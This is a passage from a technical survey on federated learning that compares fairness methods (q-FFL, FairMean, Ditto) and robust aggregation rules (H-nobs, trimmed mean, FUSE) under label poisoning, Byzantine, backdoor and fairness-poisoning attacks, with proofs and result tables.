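Let $\nabla H$ be the average fair gradient if every client were honest, $G$ the server's result after screening, and $\sigma$ the largest distance between any client's honest gradient and $\nabla H$. Zhou and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert G - \nabla H \rVert \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-\beta}\,\lVert \nabla H \rVert + \sigma .$$

The bound holds because the server discards at least as many gradients as there are malicious clients, so no gradient it keeps can be longer than the longest honest one. Honest gradients lie within $\sigma$ of $\nabla H$, so any malicious gradient the server keeps has length at most $\lVert \nabla H \rVert + \sigma$. Even if it points in the opposite direction, its distance from $\nabla H$ is at most $2\lVert \nabla H \rVert + \sigma$. Malicious gradients make up at most a fraction $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ of those the server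 keeps, and averaging the distances gives the bound.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the worst case with three clients whose honest gradients are the numbers 4, 5 and 6, with an average of 5. The second client is malicious, and the server discards the longest of the three gradients it receives. If the malicious client sends $-5.98$, its gradient is slightly shorter than 6, so the server discards the honest 6 and averages 4 and $-5.98$ to get $-0.99$. The error is 5.99, just under the bound of 6, and the model moves in the opposite direction from both honest gradients. The attack removes the honest client with the largest gradient, which under a fair objective is often the client with the highest loss.

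The convergence proofs need $C = 2\alpha/(1-\beta)$ to be less than 1, since otherwise the error can be as large as the true gradient. Because $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$, the share of malicious clients must be under one third. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example, where the share is exactly one third and $C$ is exactly 1.

Below that limit, training converges only approximately. After many rounds, the typical length of the gradient of $H$ is at most $\sigma/(1-C)$, given the most favourable choice of a free constant in the theorem. With 20 per cent of clients malicious and 20 per cent of gradients discarded, $C$ is 0.5 and the bound is $2\sigma$. The bound does not require clients to have similar data, but it becomes weaker as their data diverge. Also, $\sigma$ is measured on the gradients after fairness weighting, which can increase the differences between them. The bound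 still includes a remainder of size $\sigma$ when no client is malicious.

### Tests on spam filtering

Zhou and colleagues tested H-nobs on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 e-mails, using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They divided the training data equally among 20 clients, eight with only spam and 12 with only legitimate e-mails.

Without an attack, q-FFL at $q = 1$ reduced the variance of accuracy across clients from 480 to 269, while accuracy fell from 92.5 to 91.3 per cent. Screening out 20 per cent of the gradients then raised the variance to 331. Accuracy rose slightly, to 91.9 per cent, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the loss of fairness.

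This comparison understates the loss, because screening happened to reduce the variance of plain training. A better measure is how much the fair objective still reduces variance once the server screens gradients. Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on records of law students and of credit card customers, divided among clients by sex. The table shows the change in variance when $q$ goes from 0 to 1.

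| Dataset | No screening | 20% of gradients screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 480 → 269 (−44%) | 396 → 331 (−16%) |
| Law School | 559 → 353 (−37%) | 512 → 451 (−12%) |
| Credit Card Client | 1,195 → 987 (−17%) | 1,181 → 1,058 (−10%) |

On the first two datasets, screening removed about two thirds of the percentage reduction that q-FFL achieved. None of these runs included an attack, so this loss occurs even when the server doesn't need the protection.

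In the attack tests, four of the 20 clients were malicious. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the variance across honest clients. Zhou and colleagues did not report the variance where accuracy was below 65 per cent.

| Attack | q-FFL alone | H-nobs | q-FFL with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 (269) | 91.9 (331) | 91.5 (316) |
| Sign flipping | 61.1 | 91.0 (265) | 87.4 (143) |
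| Label flipping | 80.1 (150) | 81.5 (220) | 87.9 (61) |
| Inner product, weak | 89.8 (76) | 87.1 (437) | 90.8 (357) |
| Inner product, strong | 61.1 | 90.3 (94) | 71.1 (186) |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 76.0 (211) | 90.0 (72) | 88.1 (62) |

In the inner product attack, malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by a negative number, here $-0.5$ or $-50$. "A Little Is Enough" shifts the honest average by an amount small enough to look like ordinary variation.

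H-nobs had the highest worst-case accuracy, 81.5 per cent, compared with 71.1 for the trimmed mean and 61.1 for q-FFL alone. About 60 per cent of the e-mails were legitimate, so a model would score roughly 61 by labelling every e-mail legitimate. The median and Krum scored only 62 and 63 per cent even with no attack.

H-nobs works well against long malicious gradients but poorly against short ones. The strong inner product attack produces gradients 50 times as long as the honest average, and the server discards them. The weak version produces gradients half the length of the honest average, which should all pass. If they do, the four gradients the server discards are honest, and the attackers' share of the remainder rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Under this attack, H-nobs was less accurate than q-FFL with no defence and had a higher variance, 437 compared with 76.

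Fair weighting also made the defended systems easier to damage. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, replacing ordinary losses with q-FFL lowered worst-case accuracy from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent with norm-based screening and from 79.7 to 71.1 per cent with the trimmed mean. The variance in accuracy across honest clients showed no such pattern, since some attacks reduced it and others increased it. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their results did not settle how robustness trades off against fairness under attack.

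### Attacks that pass the screen

Sun and colleagues later checked which clients norm-based screening rejects. In the same tests as q-FFL, with ten honest clients and four attackers in each round, H-nobs rejected between 22 and 36 per cent of updates from the highest-loss fifth of honest clients, depending on the dataset. Under the worst attack for these clients, it rejected 70 to 92 per cent of their updates. It rejected between 61 and 69 per cent of malicious updates overall, but none under some attacks.

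On CIFAR-10, H-nobs did better than unscreened q-FFL under five of the seven attacks. When attackers sent random noise, for example, accuracy was 79.3 per cent with H-nobs and 13.8 per cent without it. But when they sent the average honest update with its sign reversed, accuracy was 12.2 per cent with H-nobs and 76.5 per cent without it. Zhou and colleagues had found H-nobs effective against sign flipping, but their version of the attack produced long gradients. The reversed average in Sun and colleagues' test is often shorter than many individual updates, because updates in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

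Simple arithmetic suggests why screening was so harmful here. Without it, the ten honest updates add up to ten times their average and the four attackers subtract four times that average, so the model still moves in the right direction. Screening discards the four longest honest updates. If these supplied 60 per cent of the honest total, the remaining six add up to only four times the original average, and the attackers cancel them out.

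Sun and colleagues' own method, FUSE, also checks the composition of each update. If clients differ only in their mix of classes, an honest update should be close to a positive combination of the updates that each class alone would produce. The server estimates these class updates from 20 trusted, labelled examples per class. It rejects implausibly large updates, then those that fit no such combination. FUSE rejected 86 to 99.8 per cent of malicious updates and at most 10 per cent of those from high-loss honest clients. An attack designed to imitate a plausible mix of classes still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4 to 65.6 per cent.

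Like H-nobs, FUSE needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious. If the estimate is too high, screening can remove more of the honest clients' fairness weight. In a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues kept the estimate at four attackers while reducing the true number from four to zero. The lowest share of honest clients' fairness weight to survive screening fell from 84 to 61 per cent, though accuracy remained stable.

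Defences that don't measure length can also harm minorities. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, studied a rule that counts how many clients want to raise each model parameter and how many want to lower it. If agreement is too weak, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the average. One client in ten was trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model misclassify any image containing it. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, the rule cut the backdoor's success rate from 91 to 30 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 72 to 57 per cent and the gap between the best and worst recognised classes grew from 57 to 90 points. When clients' data was more similar, the gap grew only from 35 to 46 points. This is probably because the parameters for a class often lack broad agreement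 when only a few clients hold examples of it.

### When a plain mean beats robust rules

Screening makes most sense against clients that may send anything. Clients that only have bad labels are a weaker threat, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, showed that a plain mean can then be the better choice. Their analysis uses three quantities:

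- $\delta$, the share of poisoned clients
- $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, which measures heterogeneity
- $A$, the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, which measures the strength of the attack

If attackers can send anything, $A$ is unbounded and the mean offers no protection. Label poisoning limits $A$ because the client still computes a real gradient on real inputs. In a simple classifier, each sample's gradient is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Changing the label changes that difference by at most a fixed amount.

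Peng and colleagues proved that the error remaining after long training, measured by the squared gradient, is at most of order $\delta^2 A^2$ for the mean and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule, where $\rho$ describes how closely the rule tracks the honest average. Robust rules therefore do well when honest clients are similar, but their performance worsens as those clients differ more. Peng and colleagues also proved that any rule that does not know which clients are poisoned has an error of at least order $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$ in some cases. The mean therefore achieves the best possible order when the data are so uneven that $\xi$ is as large as $A$. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, which is about 1.6 with 10 per cent of clients poisoned and 25 with 40 per cent.

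Peng and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten clients, one of which was poisoned and relabelled 0 as 9, 1 as 8, and so on. They varied how unevenly the digits were spread across clients. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the plain mean, the trimmed mean and LFighter, a defence against label poisoning that groups gradients into clusters and discards the suspicious ones.

| Data across clients | Poisoned client's labels flipped | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
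|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | None | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Similar | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Uneven | None | 94.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Uneven | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.5 |
| Extremely uneven | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| Extremely uneven | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 81.6 |

With extremely uneven data and no attack, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points below the plain mean. The plain mean lost only about 9.5 points under full poisoning, so the defence did more damage than the attack. Trimming can do this because it discards updates from clients with rare data. For example, if two clients in ten hold all the examples of a digit, their updates may raise a parameter by 10 while the others leave it at 0. The plain mean is then 2, but a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values is 0, so the model learns nothing from those two clients.

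The mean was the best choice only when the data were very uneven or the poisoning was weak. With moderately uneven data and every label flipped, LFighter was 11 points more accurate than the mean. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the finding to networks without a central server, again for very uneven data and only under certain conditions on how the clients are connected and where the poisoned ones are.

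Label poisoning can also be a strong attack. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker chooses which labels to flip to do the most damage. This consistently did more harm than random flipping, and in some tests nearly as much as a direct attack on gradients. The attack was designed for the plain mean, but it also damaged models trained with the median and the trimmed mean. A limit on $A$ bounds the damage, but the damage can still be serious.

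### How FairMean limits the weight of a high loss

Zheng and colleagues built FairMean on the result for the plain mean. The server averages all the gradients and discards none, so honest minorities stay in. Clients with high losses still get extra weight, but only up to a limit. A client with loss $z$ multiplies its gradient by

$$a(z) = 1 + \kappa\,\frac{z}{z+\tau}.$$

A client's weight is 1 when its loss is zero and rises with the loss, but never exceeds $1 + \kappa$. When the loss equals $\tau$, the client receives half of the maximum bonus $\kappa$. Under q-FFL, by contrast, the multiplier $z^q$ has no upper limit.

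The weight comes from replacing each client's loss $z$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \kappa\left[z - \tau\log\!\left(1+\frac{z}{\tau}\right)\right],$$

whose derivative is $a(z)$. Zheng and colleagues show that the average of $\phi$ over honest clients equals $\phi$ of their average loss plus $\kappa$ times a measure of how unequal their losses are. Minimising it therefore penalises inequality directly. They also prove that, without poisoning, the best model under this objective has no more inequality, by their measure, than the best model under the ordinary average loss.

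In the ten-client example with $\kappa = \tau = 1$, each honest client with a loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.33, and the poisoned client with a loss of 2.5 gets 1.71. The poisoned client's share of the total is

$$\frac{1.71}{9 \times 1.33 + 1.71} = 12.5\%,$$

compared with 10 per cent under equal weighting and 36 per cent under q-FFL at $q = 1$. Even if its loss were infinite and the other losses were zero, its share would be only 2/11, or 18 per cent.

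The clinic with the old scanner would also get 12.5 per cent of the weight. That is only 1.29 times an ordinary client's weight, compared with five times under q-FFL. FairMean limits the harm a poisoned client can do, but it also gives less help to an honest client with a high loss. The earlier one-parameter model, in which nine clients' data fit best at 0 and the tenth client's at 10, shows both effects. With $\kappa = \tau = 1$, FairMean sets the parameter to about 1.2. If the tenth client is poisoned, each honest client's loss is about 1.5, compared with 10.5 under q-FFL at $q = 1$. If the tenth client is honest, its loss falls only from 81 under plain averaging to about 77, while q-FFL would reduce it to about 46.

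Zheng and colleagues also bound the error that poisoned clients cause. Let $G$ now be the greatest length of an honest client's gradient, with $A$ and $\delta$ as before. The distance between the server's averaged gradient and the gradient of the honest clients' fair objective is at most

$$\delta\,\bigl[(1+\kappa)A + 2\kappa G\bigr].$$

The bound is proportional to the share of poisoned clients and falls to zero when there are none, unlike the bound for H-nobs. Fairness loosens the bound. At $\kappa = 0$ the method is plain averaging and the bound is $\delta A$, while at $\kappa = 1$ it is $2\delta(A+G)$, four times as large if $A$ and $G$ are equal. Zheng and colleagues prove that $A$ is finite for a broad class of models under label poisoning. Like Peng and colleagues, they use the observation that changing a label changes a gradient by a limited amount.

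### FairMean's results on CIFAR-10

Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 with ten clients whose data were very uneven. Two of the clients poisoned their labels. In the random attack, they replaced each label with a random wrong one. In the pairwise attack, they relabelled class 0 as 9, class 1 as 8, and so on. The table gives the honest clients' average accuracy, the variance of their accuracy, and the lowest accuracy among them.

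| Method | Random: average | Random: variance | Random: worst | Pairwise: average | Pairwise: variance | Pairwise: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.6 | 178 | 37.6 | 60.0 | 203 | 33.0 |
| q-FFL | 60.6 | 106 | 46.3 | 62.7 | 131 | 38.4 |
| AdaFed | 61.2 | 111 | 46.0 | 61.7 | 106 | 50.5 |
| FedMGDA+ | 55.9 | 104 | 45.2 | 63.1 | 118 | 49.0 |
| H-nobs | 63.4 | 108 | 50.8 | 56.4 | 161 | 41.2 |
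| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 32.7 | 407 | 0.5 | 34.3 | 380 | 8.7 |
| FairMean | 61.5 | 85 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 99 | 51.0 |

FairMean had the lowest variance and the highest worst-client accuracy under both attacks, although other methods had a higher average. Its lead was sometimes narrow. AdaFed rescales clients' gradients and then looks for a direction that lowers every client's loss. Under pairwise flips, it came within half a point of FairMean's worst-client accuracy and had a slightly higher average. The tables give no margins of error, so a difference of half a point means little. Without an attack, AdaFed also had the lower variance, 31.8 compared with 34.5. On Fashion MNIST, FairMean was far ahead of AdaFed, but H-nobs came close. Its worst-client accuracy under random flips was 69.6 per cent, compared with 70.6 for FairMean, and its average was higher under both attacks.

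Combining q-FFL with a trimmed mean gave by far the worst result. Under random flips, average accuracy fell to 32.7 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for q-FFL without a defence, and one honest client got almost every prediction wrong. On Spambase, however, the same combination was the best of the three main methods under label flipping. The difference probably comes from how many clients hold the minority's data. Eight of the 20 Spambase clients had spam, so trimming four values from each end could not remove all of their contributions. With CIFAR-10 data this uneven, one or two clients may hold most of the images in a class, and trimming can remove their contribution entirely.

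Undefended q-FFL matched FedAvg's average accuracy under random flips and beat it by nearly three points under pairwise flips, and its worst-served honest client did better under both attacks. On Fashion MNIST, its average was 5 to 7 points higher. By contrast, random labels hurt TERM badly. One possible reason for the difference is that flipped labels hurt some honest clients much more than others when data are very uneven. Those clients' losses then rise, so q-FFL gives more weight to them as well as to the poisoned clients. TERM's exponential weighting at $t = 1$ may also have been more aggressive than q-FFL's setting in these tests, and the networks and datasets differed.

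The comparison without attacks favours the screening methods. H-nobs and q-FFL with a trimmed mean score exactly the same as q-FFL in this comparison, because they remove no clients when the expected number of attackers is set to zero. In practice, an operator would not know that screening could be turned off. FairMean needs no estimate of the number of poisoned clients, so its score without an attack is closer to what an operator would get.

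### A cap that clients apply themselves

FairMean's main limitation is that the clients enforce the cap. Each client computes its loss, gradient and weight, then sends only the product of the gradient and the weight, which the server averages. A poisoned client that otherwise follows the procedure will apply a weight of at most $1 + \kappa$, but a client with altered software can multiply its gradient by 1,000, and nothing in FairMean will stop it. The error bound then no longer applies, because $A$ has no limit. Zheng and colleagues designed and tested the method only for label poisoning.

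If clients sent their loss and their unweighted gradient separately, the server could apply the weights itself, and a client would gain very little by lying about its loss. In the ten-client example, claiming an infinite loss would raise the tenth client's weight from 1.71 to 2 and its share from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, whereas the same lie would give it complete control under AFL. As with q-FFL, though, clients would have to reveal their losses.

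A client could still enlarge or reverse the gradient itself, so the server would also have to limit the length of the gradients it receives. Clipping is gentler than screening because it shortens a long gradient but keeps its direction. A common version, centred clipping, limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference point. However, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that outliers can bias centred clipping. It can fail when data are very uneven and many clients are malicious. The paper proposes a rule based on a loss that stops growing beyond a certain distance. An update beyond that distance has no pull on the result, so an honest client with unusual data could again lose its influence.

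## Giving each client its own model: Ditto

q-FFL, H-nobs and FairMean all train one global model, so an honest client with unusual data can only get a better model by pulling the shared one towards itself. A poisoned client pulls on it in the same way. Ditto avoids much of this competition by giving each client a model of its own, an approach called personalised federated learning. Li and colleagues proposed it in 2021, in the same paper that showed TERM failing under attack.

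### The Ditto objective

Client $k$ looks for a personal model $v_k$ that solves

$$\min_{v_k} \; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2 ,$$

where $F_k$ is the client's own loss and $w^*$ is the best global model, normally the one FedAvg aims for. The second term penalises distance from the global model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ each client trains alone. As $\lambda$ grows very large, every personal model becomes the global model.

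In the earlier one-parameter model, nine clients' data fit best at 0 and the tenth client's at 10, and plain averaging sets the global parameter to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, Ditto gives the nine clients a personal parameter of 0.33 and the tenth client 7. Compared with plain averaging, this cuts the loss from 1 to 0.11 for each of the nine and from 81 to 9 for the tenth. Ditto does this without having to detect whether the tenth client is honest or poisoned. If the client is honest, its loss is far below the roughly 46 it has under q-FFL at $q = 1$, and if it is poisoned, it does little harm to the others.

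Every loss in this example would be zero at $\lambda = 0$, so collaboration can't improve on local training. But real clients have limited data, and a model trained on a small sample also fits chance patterns in it. Other clients' data help to correct for this, so the best $\lambda$ is usually above zero.

### One round of training

The server sends the current global model $w^t$ to a random selection of clients. Each of them trains a copy of it on local data, as in FedAvg, and also updates its personal model with several steps of

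$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - \eta\,\bigl[\nabla F_k(v_k) + \lambda\,(v_k - w^t)\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient improves the fit to the client's data, and the other term moves the personal model towards the global one. The client sends back only the change to its copy of the global model, and the server averages these changes. The personal model stays on the device until the server next selects that client.

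Clients therefore send no more than they do in FedAvg, and they report no losses that could raise their weight. The server can also replace the average with any other aggregation rule. Li and colleagues point out that Ditto uses no more of the privacy budget than ordinary training if clients add the same noise for differential privacy in both. *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) develops a differentially private version of Ditto and chooses the number of rounds by analyzing how the noise affects the personal models.

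A simpler approach is to finish training the global model first and then let clients adapt it. Li and colleagues found that this worked less well than Ditto under a strong model replacement attack. They suggest that clients benefit from using early versions of the global model, before the attack has corrupted it.

### How much to rely on the global model

Li and colleagues derived the best $\lambda$ for a simple estimation problem. There are $K$ clients, and each wants to estimate a number of its own from $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The honest clients' true numbers vary around a common centre with variance $\tau^2$. $K_a$ of the clients are malicious, and their numbers vary around the same centre with a larger variance $\tau_a^2$. If $\hat w_k$ is the average of client $k$'s observations and $w^*$ is the average over all clients, Ditto's estimate is

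$$\hat v_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\hat w_k + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,w^* ,$$

and the value of $\lambda$ that minimises an honest client's expected error is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2 + \dfrac{K_a\,(\tau_a^2 - \tau^2)}{K(K-1)}} .$$

Clients should rely less on the global model when they have more data, when honest clients differ more, and when attackers are more numerous or more extreme. Li and colleagues also proved that the same $\lambda$ makes honest clients' errors as even as Ditto can, so accuracy and performance fairness do not conflict in this problem.

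With ten clients, ten observations per client, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 0.1$ and no attackers, $\lambda^*$ is 1.0, and each client's estimate is half local and half global. If three clients are malicious with $\tau_a^2 = 4.1$, the denominator of $\lambda^*$ rises from 0.1 to 0.233 and $\lambda^*$ falls to about 0.43, which makes the estimate 30 per cent global. The table shows an honest client's expected squared error.

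| Setting | No attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Local only ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| $\lambda = 0.43$ | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| Global only | 0.100 | 0.220 |

Both intermediate settings beat the two extremes in either case, so a client that misjudges the attack still gains from Ditto here. But these attackers are mild, because their numbers vary around the same centre as everyone else's and partly cancel out. Attackers free to send anything could all push in one direction. Ditto would reduce the damage by a fixed proportion but set no upper limit on it. If the attackers moved the global average by 100, the model of a client using $\lambda = 0.43$ would move by 30.

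### Results in the 2021 experiments

Li and colleagues tested Ditto under the same three attacks as TERM: random labels, random updates and model replacement. The table gives honest clients' average accuracy in per cent, with each client choosing its own $\lambda$.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Local only | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, none | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, 20% label poisoning | 89.7 | 87.4 | 94.4 |
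| Fashion MNIST, 80% label poisoning | 75.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, 50% model replacement | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| FEMNIST, none | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| FEMNIST, 20% label poisoning | 77.3 | 62.0 | 80.2 |
| FEMNIST, 50% random updates | 70.3 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| FEMNIST, 10% model replacement | 51.7 | 62.2 | 68.5 |

On Fashion MNIST, Ditto lost no accuracy when 20 per cent of clients were poisoned. Across all datasets and attacks, it was on average about 6 points more accurate than the strongest robust baseline. On clean data, it beat TERM by 5 points and reduced the variance across clients by about 10 per cent.

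Part of the 6-point lead comes from personalisation itself rather than from resistance to attacks. On StackOverflow, a dataset in which the model predicts the tags of users' questions, plain averaging scored 15.5 per cent without any attackers and Ditto scored 31.7. Purely local training, which attackers cannot affect, scored 31.1. The robust baselines train a single model, as plain averaging does, so they share its disadvantage.

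On Fashion MNIST and FEMNIST, local training or plain averaging beat Ditto in only three of 18 attacked settings, and never by more than a point. On the vehicle data, however, local training beat Ditto in six of nine attacked settings, by up to 2.3 points.

Ditto did worst on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which each client holds pictures of one person. When 10 to 20 per cent of clients carried out model replacement attacks, Ditto's accuracy was between 68.9 and 69.9 per cent, about the same as local training. The coordinate-wise median scored between 87.0 and 89.1 per cent, and its accuracy also varied less from client to client. The CelebA clients had too little data to do well alone, so they needed the good shared model that the median preserved more than Ditto's protection, which mostly helped them ignore a bad one.

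### Choosing λ during an attack

Ditto's performance depends heavily on $\lambda$. When half of the Fashion MNIST clients replaced their models, Ditto scored 87.3 per cent at $\lambda = 0.1$ but 60.6 at $\lambda = 2$. On FEMNIST with 20 per cent of clients label-poisoned, it scored 80.3 per cent at $\lambda = 1$ but 70.9 at $\lambda = 0.01$. A high $\lambda$ keeps each client's model close to the global model, which is harmful if a strong attack has corrupted the global model. When the attack is weak, the global model is still useful, and a low $\lambda$ makes less use of it.

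In the experiments, each client picked from a short list of values by testing them on a small part of its own data. Li and colleagues assumed that clients knew whether the attack was strong, which determined the list they used. They counted an attack as strong if it used model replacement or involved more than half of the clients. A real client sees only its own data and the global model, so it would have to guess. With this knowledge, clients that chose their own values scored at most 4.3 points lower than they did with the best single value for all of them.

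Clients with fewer than four validation samples could not make even this choice, so they used a fixed value of 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise. Each client set aside 8 per cent of its data for validation, so this rule applied to clients with fewer than about 50 samples in total.

Scarce data also make a client more vulnerable to the attack itself. If every client in the worked example had one observation instead of ten, the best $\lambda$ with three attackers would be 4.3, which gives the global model 81 per cent of the weight in each client's estimate. Even with the best $\lambda$ in each case, the attack would raise an honest client's expected error by 0.088, about five times the increase with ten observations. Performance fairness is partly meant to help clients with little data, and they need the global model most.

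Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, studied the same choice for a related method. Each client minimises a mixture of its own loss and the honest clients' average loss, with a share $c$ on the average, and uses robust aggregation to estimate the gradient of that average. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best share is roughly

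$$c^* \approx \frac{\sqrt{D/m} - \Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $D$ measures the complexity of the model, $m$ is the number of samples per client, $\Phi$ is the difference between the client's data and everyone else's, $f/n$ is the share of attackers, and $G$ measures how much honest gradients differ. If $\Phi$ exceeds $\sqrt{D/m}$, the client should train alone even when attackers are few. Otherwise, more attackers mean less collaboration.

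Tests with 20 clients supported this. With nine attackers, full collaboration scored below 50 per cent, even with a strong robust rule. With three or six attackers and little data per client, partial collaboration did best. Allouah and colleagues left to future work methods that, like Ditto, pull personal models towards a global one.

### Protecting the shared model

Ditto does not repair the global model. On Fashion MNIST, with half of the clients replacing their models, the global model was 27.5 per cent accurate for honest clients. A phone that has just joined, or one that cannot train its own model, would have to use this global model.

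The server can add a robust rule to Ditto, and the combination can do better than either defence alone. On FEMNIST with 10 per cent model replacement, clipping alone scored 79.5 per cent, Ditto alone about 69 and the combination 81.3. With 20 per cent, clipping alone fell to 6.1 per cent, while the combination scored 67.2. The result depends on the rule, though. On CelebA, Li and colleagues combined Ditto with multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, and reached only about 71 per cent under model replacement. They did not report a combination with the median, which had done much better alone.

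Robust rules still work less well when honest clients differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the model, so that each client keeps a private output layer and all clients train the earlier layers together through a robust rule. For a broad class of such rules, the rule's squared error is at most a constant $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean, where $\kappa$ typically grows with the share of attackers. A private output layer can capture much of what makes a client unusual, which makes the honest updates to the shared layers more alike and reduces the rule's error.

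Toso and colleagues proved that differences between clients then cause no permanent error. Their proof assumes that one set of shared layers can suit every honest client, given the right output layer. Part of the remaining error shrinks only as clients gain more samples, so having little data is still a problem.

### Backdoors in personal models

Li and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and left backdoors to future work. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) found that existing backdoor attacks failed against personalised models on Fashion MNIST because clients' training on clean data diluted the backdoor. But an attack they designed for personalised learning succeeded, and they warned that adding defences to such systems "may offer a false sense of security".

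*Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Ditto on CIFAR-10 with 10 malicious clients out of 100. Six earlier attacks succeeded on 69 to 79 per cent of images containing the hidden pattern, and a new one succeeded on 94 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 77 and 80 per cent under all seven attacks.

Fan and colleagues also traced how two of the earlier attacks reached personal models in Ditto and two similar methods. The attacks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on the global model and typically 60 to 80 per cent on personal ones. When the researchers removed the term that pulls personal models towards the global model, that rate dropped to about 10 per cent. The backdoor therefore reaches personal models through the same term that lets honest clients help one another. A client that tunes $\lambda$ on clean validation data would probably not notice the backdoor,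 since it barely affects accuracy on such data.

Results for other personalised methods vary. In FedBN, clients share everything except the layers that normalise signals inside the network. Fan and colleagues found that the six earlier attacks succeeded against it between 28 and 59 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and found that even a classic backdoor attack succeeded against FedBN more than 92 per cent of the time on each of four datasets. The two studies used different attacks and lengths of training, so they do not show how much protection FedBN gives in general, but they do show that personalisation is not a dependable defence against backdoors. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on personal models that continue to adapt while in use.

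### Personal models and group fairness

Li and colleagues define fairness as even accuracy across clients, and Ditto has no term for how a model treats groups of people. A personal model can even reproduce a client's bias more closely than the global model does. If a bank's records wrongly mark many good borrowers from one group as defaulters, a model fitted to those records will learn the error, and a validation set drawn from the same records will not reveal it. Data from other banks might correct the error through the global model, but a bank that lowers $\lambda$ to protect itself from attackers also loses some of that correction.

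## A client that raises group bias while keeping accuracy

A bank with biased records can unintentionally make the shared model less fair, but a malicious client can do so deliberately without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. Most checks for poisoning look for falling accuracy or for updates that differ sharply from the rest, so they can miss this attack.

### How bias can grow at no cost in accuracy

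In the earlier lending example, 80 per cent of the model's decisions were correct and the demographic parity gap was 0.20. Suppose the model instead approves 35 of the 50 good borrowers and no bad ones in the first group, and all 50 good borrowers and 25 bad ones in the second. Compared with before, it approves five fewer good borrowers and five fewer bad ones in the first group, and five more of each in the second. The added and removed errors cancel out in each group, so accuracy is still 80 per cent, but the demographic parity gap has doubled to 0.40 and the equal opportunity gap has risen from 0.10 to 0.30.

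Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, designed an attack that steers training towards models of this kind. The malicious client minimises

$$l(w) - \lambda\, M(w),$$

where $l$ is the ordinary training loss, $M$ is a measure of the gap between groups, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. The first term keeps the model accurate and the second rewards a larger gap. With a plus sign in place of the minus, this would be a common objective for training a fair model.

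A simple approximation shows why the attack can add bias with little increase in loss. The loss is almost flat near its minimum, so suppose that moving the parameter a distance $d$ from there raises the loss by $\tfrac{h}{2}d^2$ and the gap by $g\,d$. The client's objective is then lowest at $d = \lambda g/h$, where the gap has risen by $\lambda g^2/h$ and the loss by $\lambda^2 g^2/(2h)$. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the added bias but quadruples the added loss, so the added loss is tiny for a mild attack but noticeable for a strong one.

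### Why the usual checks have little to notice

A server that tests updates for accuracy may even rank the malicious one above honest ones. In *PFAttack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a client that wants to undo fair training because it has lowered the model's accuracy somewhat. They split US census records among 51 clients, one for each state or equivalent area. A single client attacked in only two rounds, when the model had nearly converged. The gap between white and non-white people grew under all four fair training methods tested, and accuracy rose.

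Distance checks can fail too. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairis* that a fairness-poisoning update can look normal in size and accuracy and be abnormal only in its fairness. Gao and colleagues' attack changed the model's parameters only slightly and still worked when the server used a trimmed mean, a median or Krum. Not every attack that raises bias is this hard to detect, however, and robust rules limit some of the attacks described below.

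### Results on the Adult dataset

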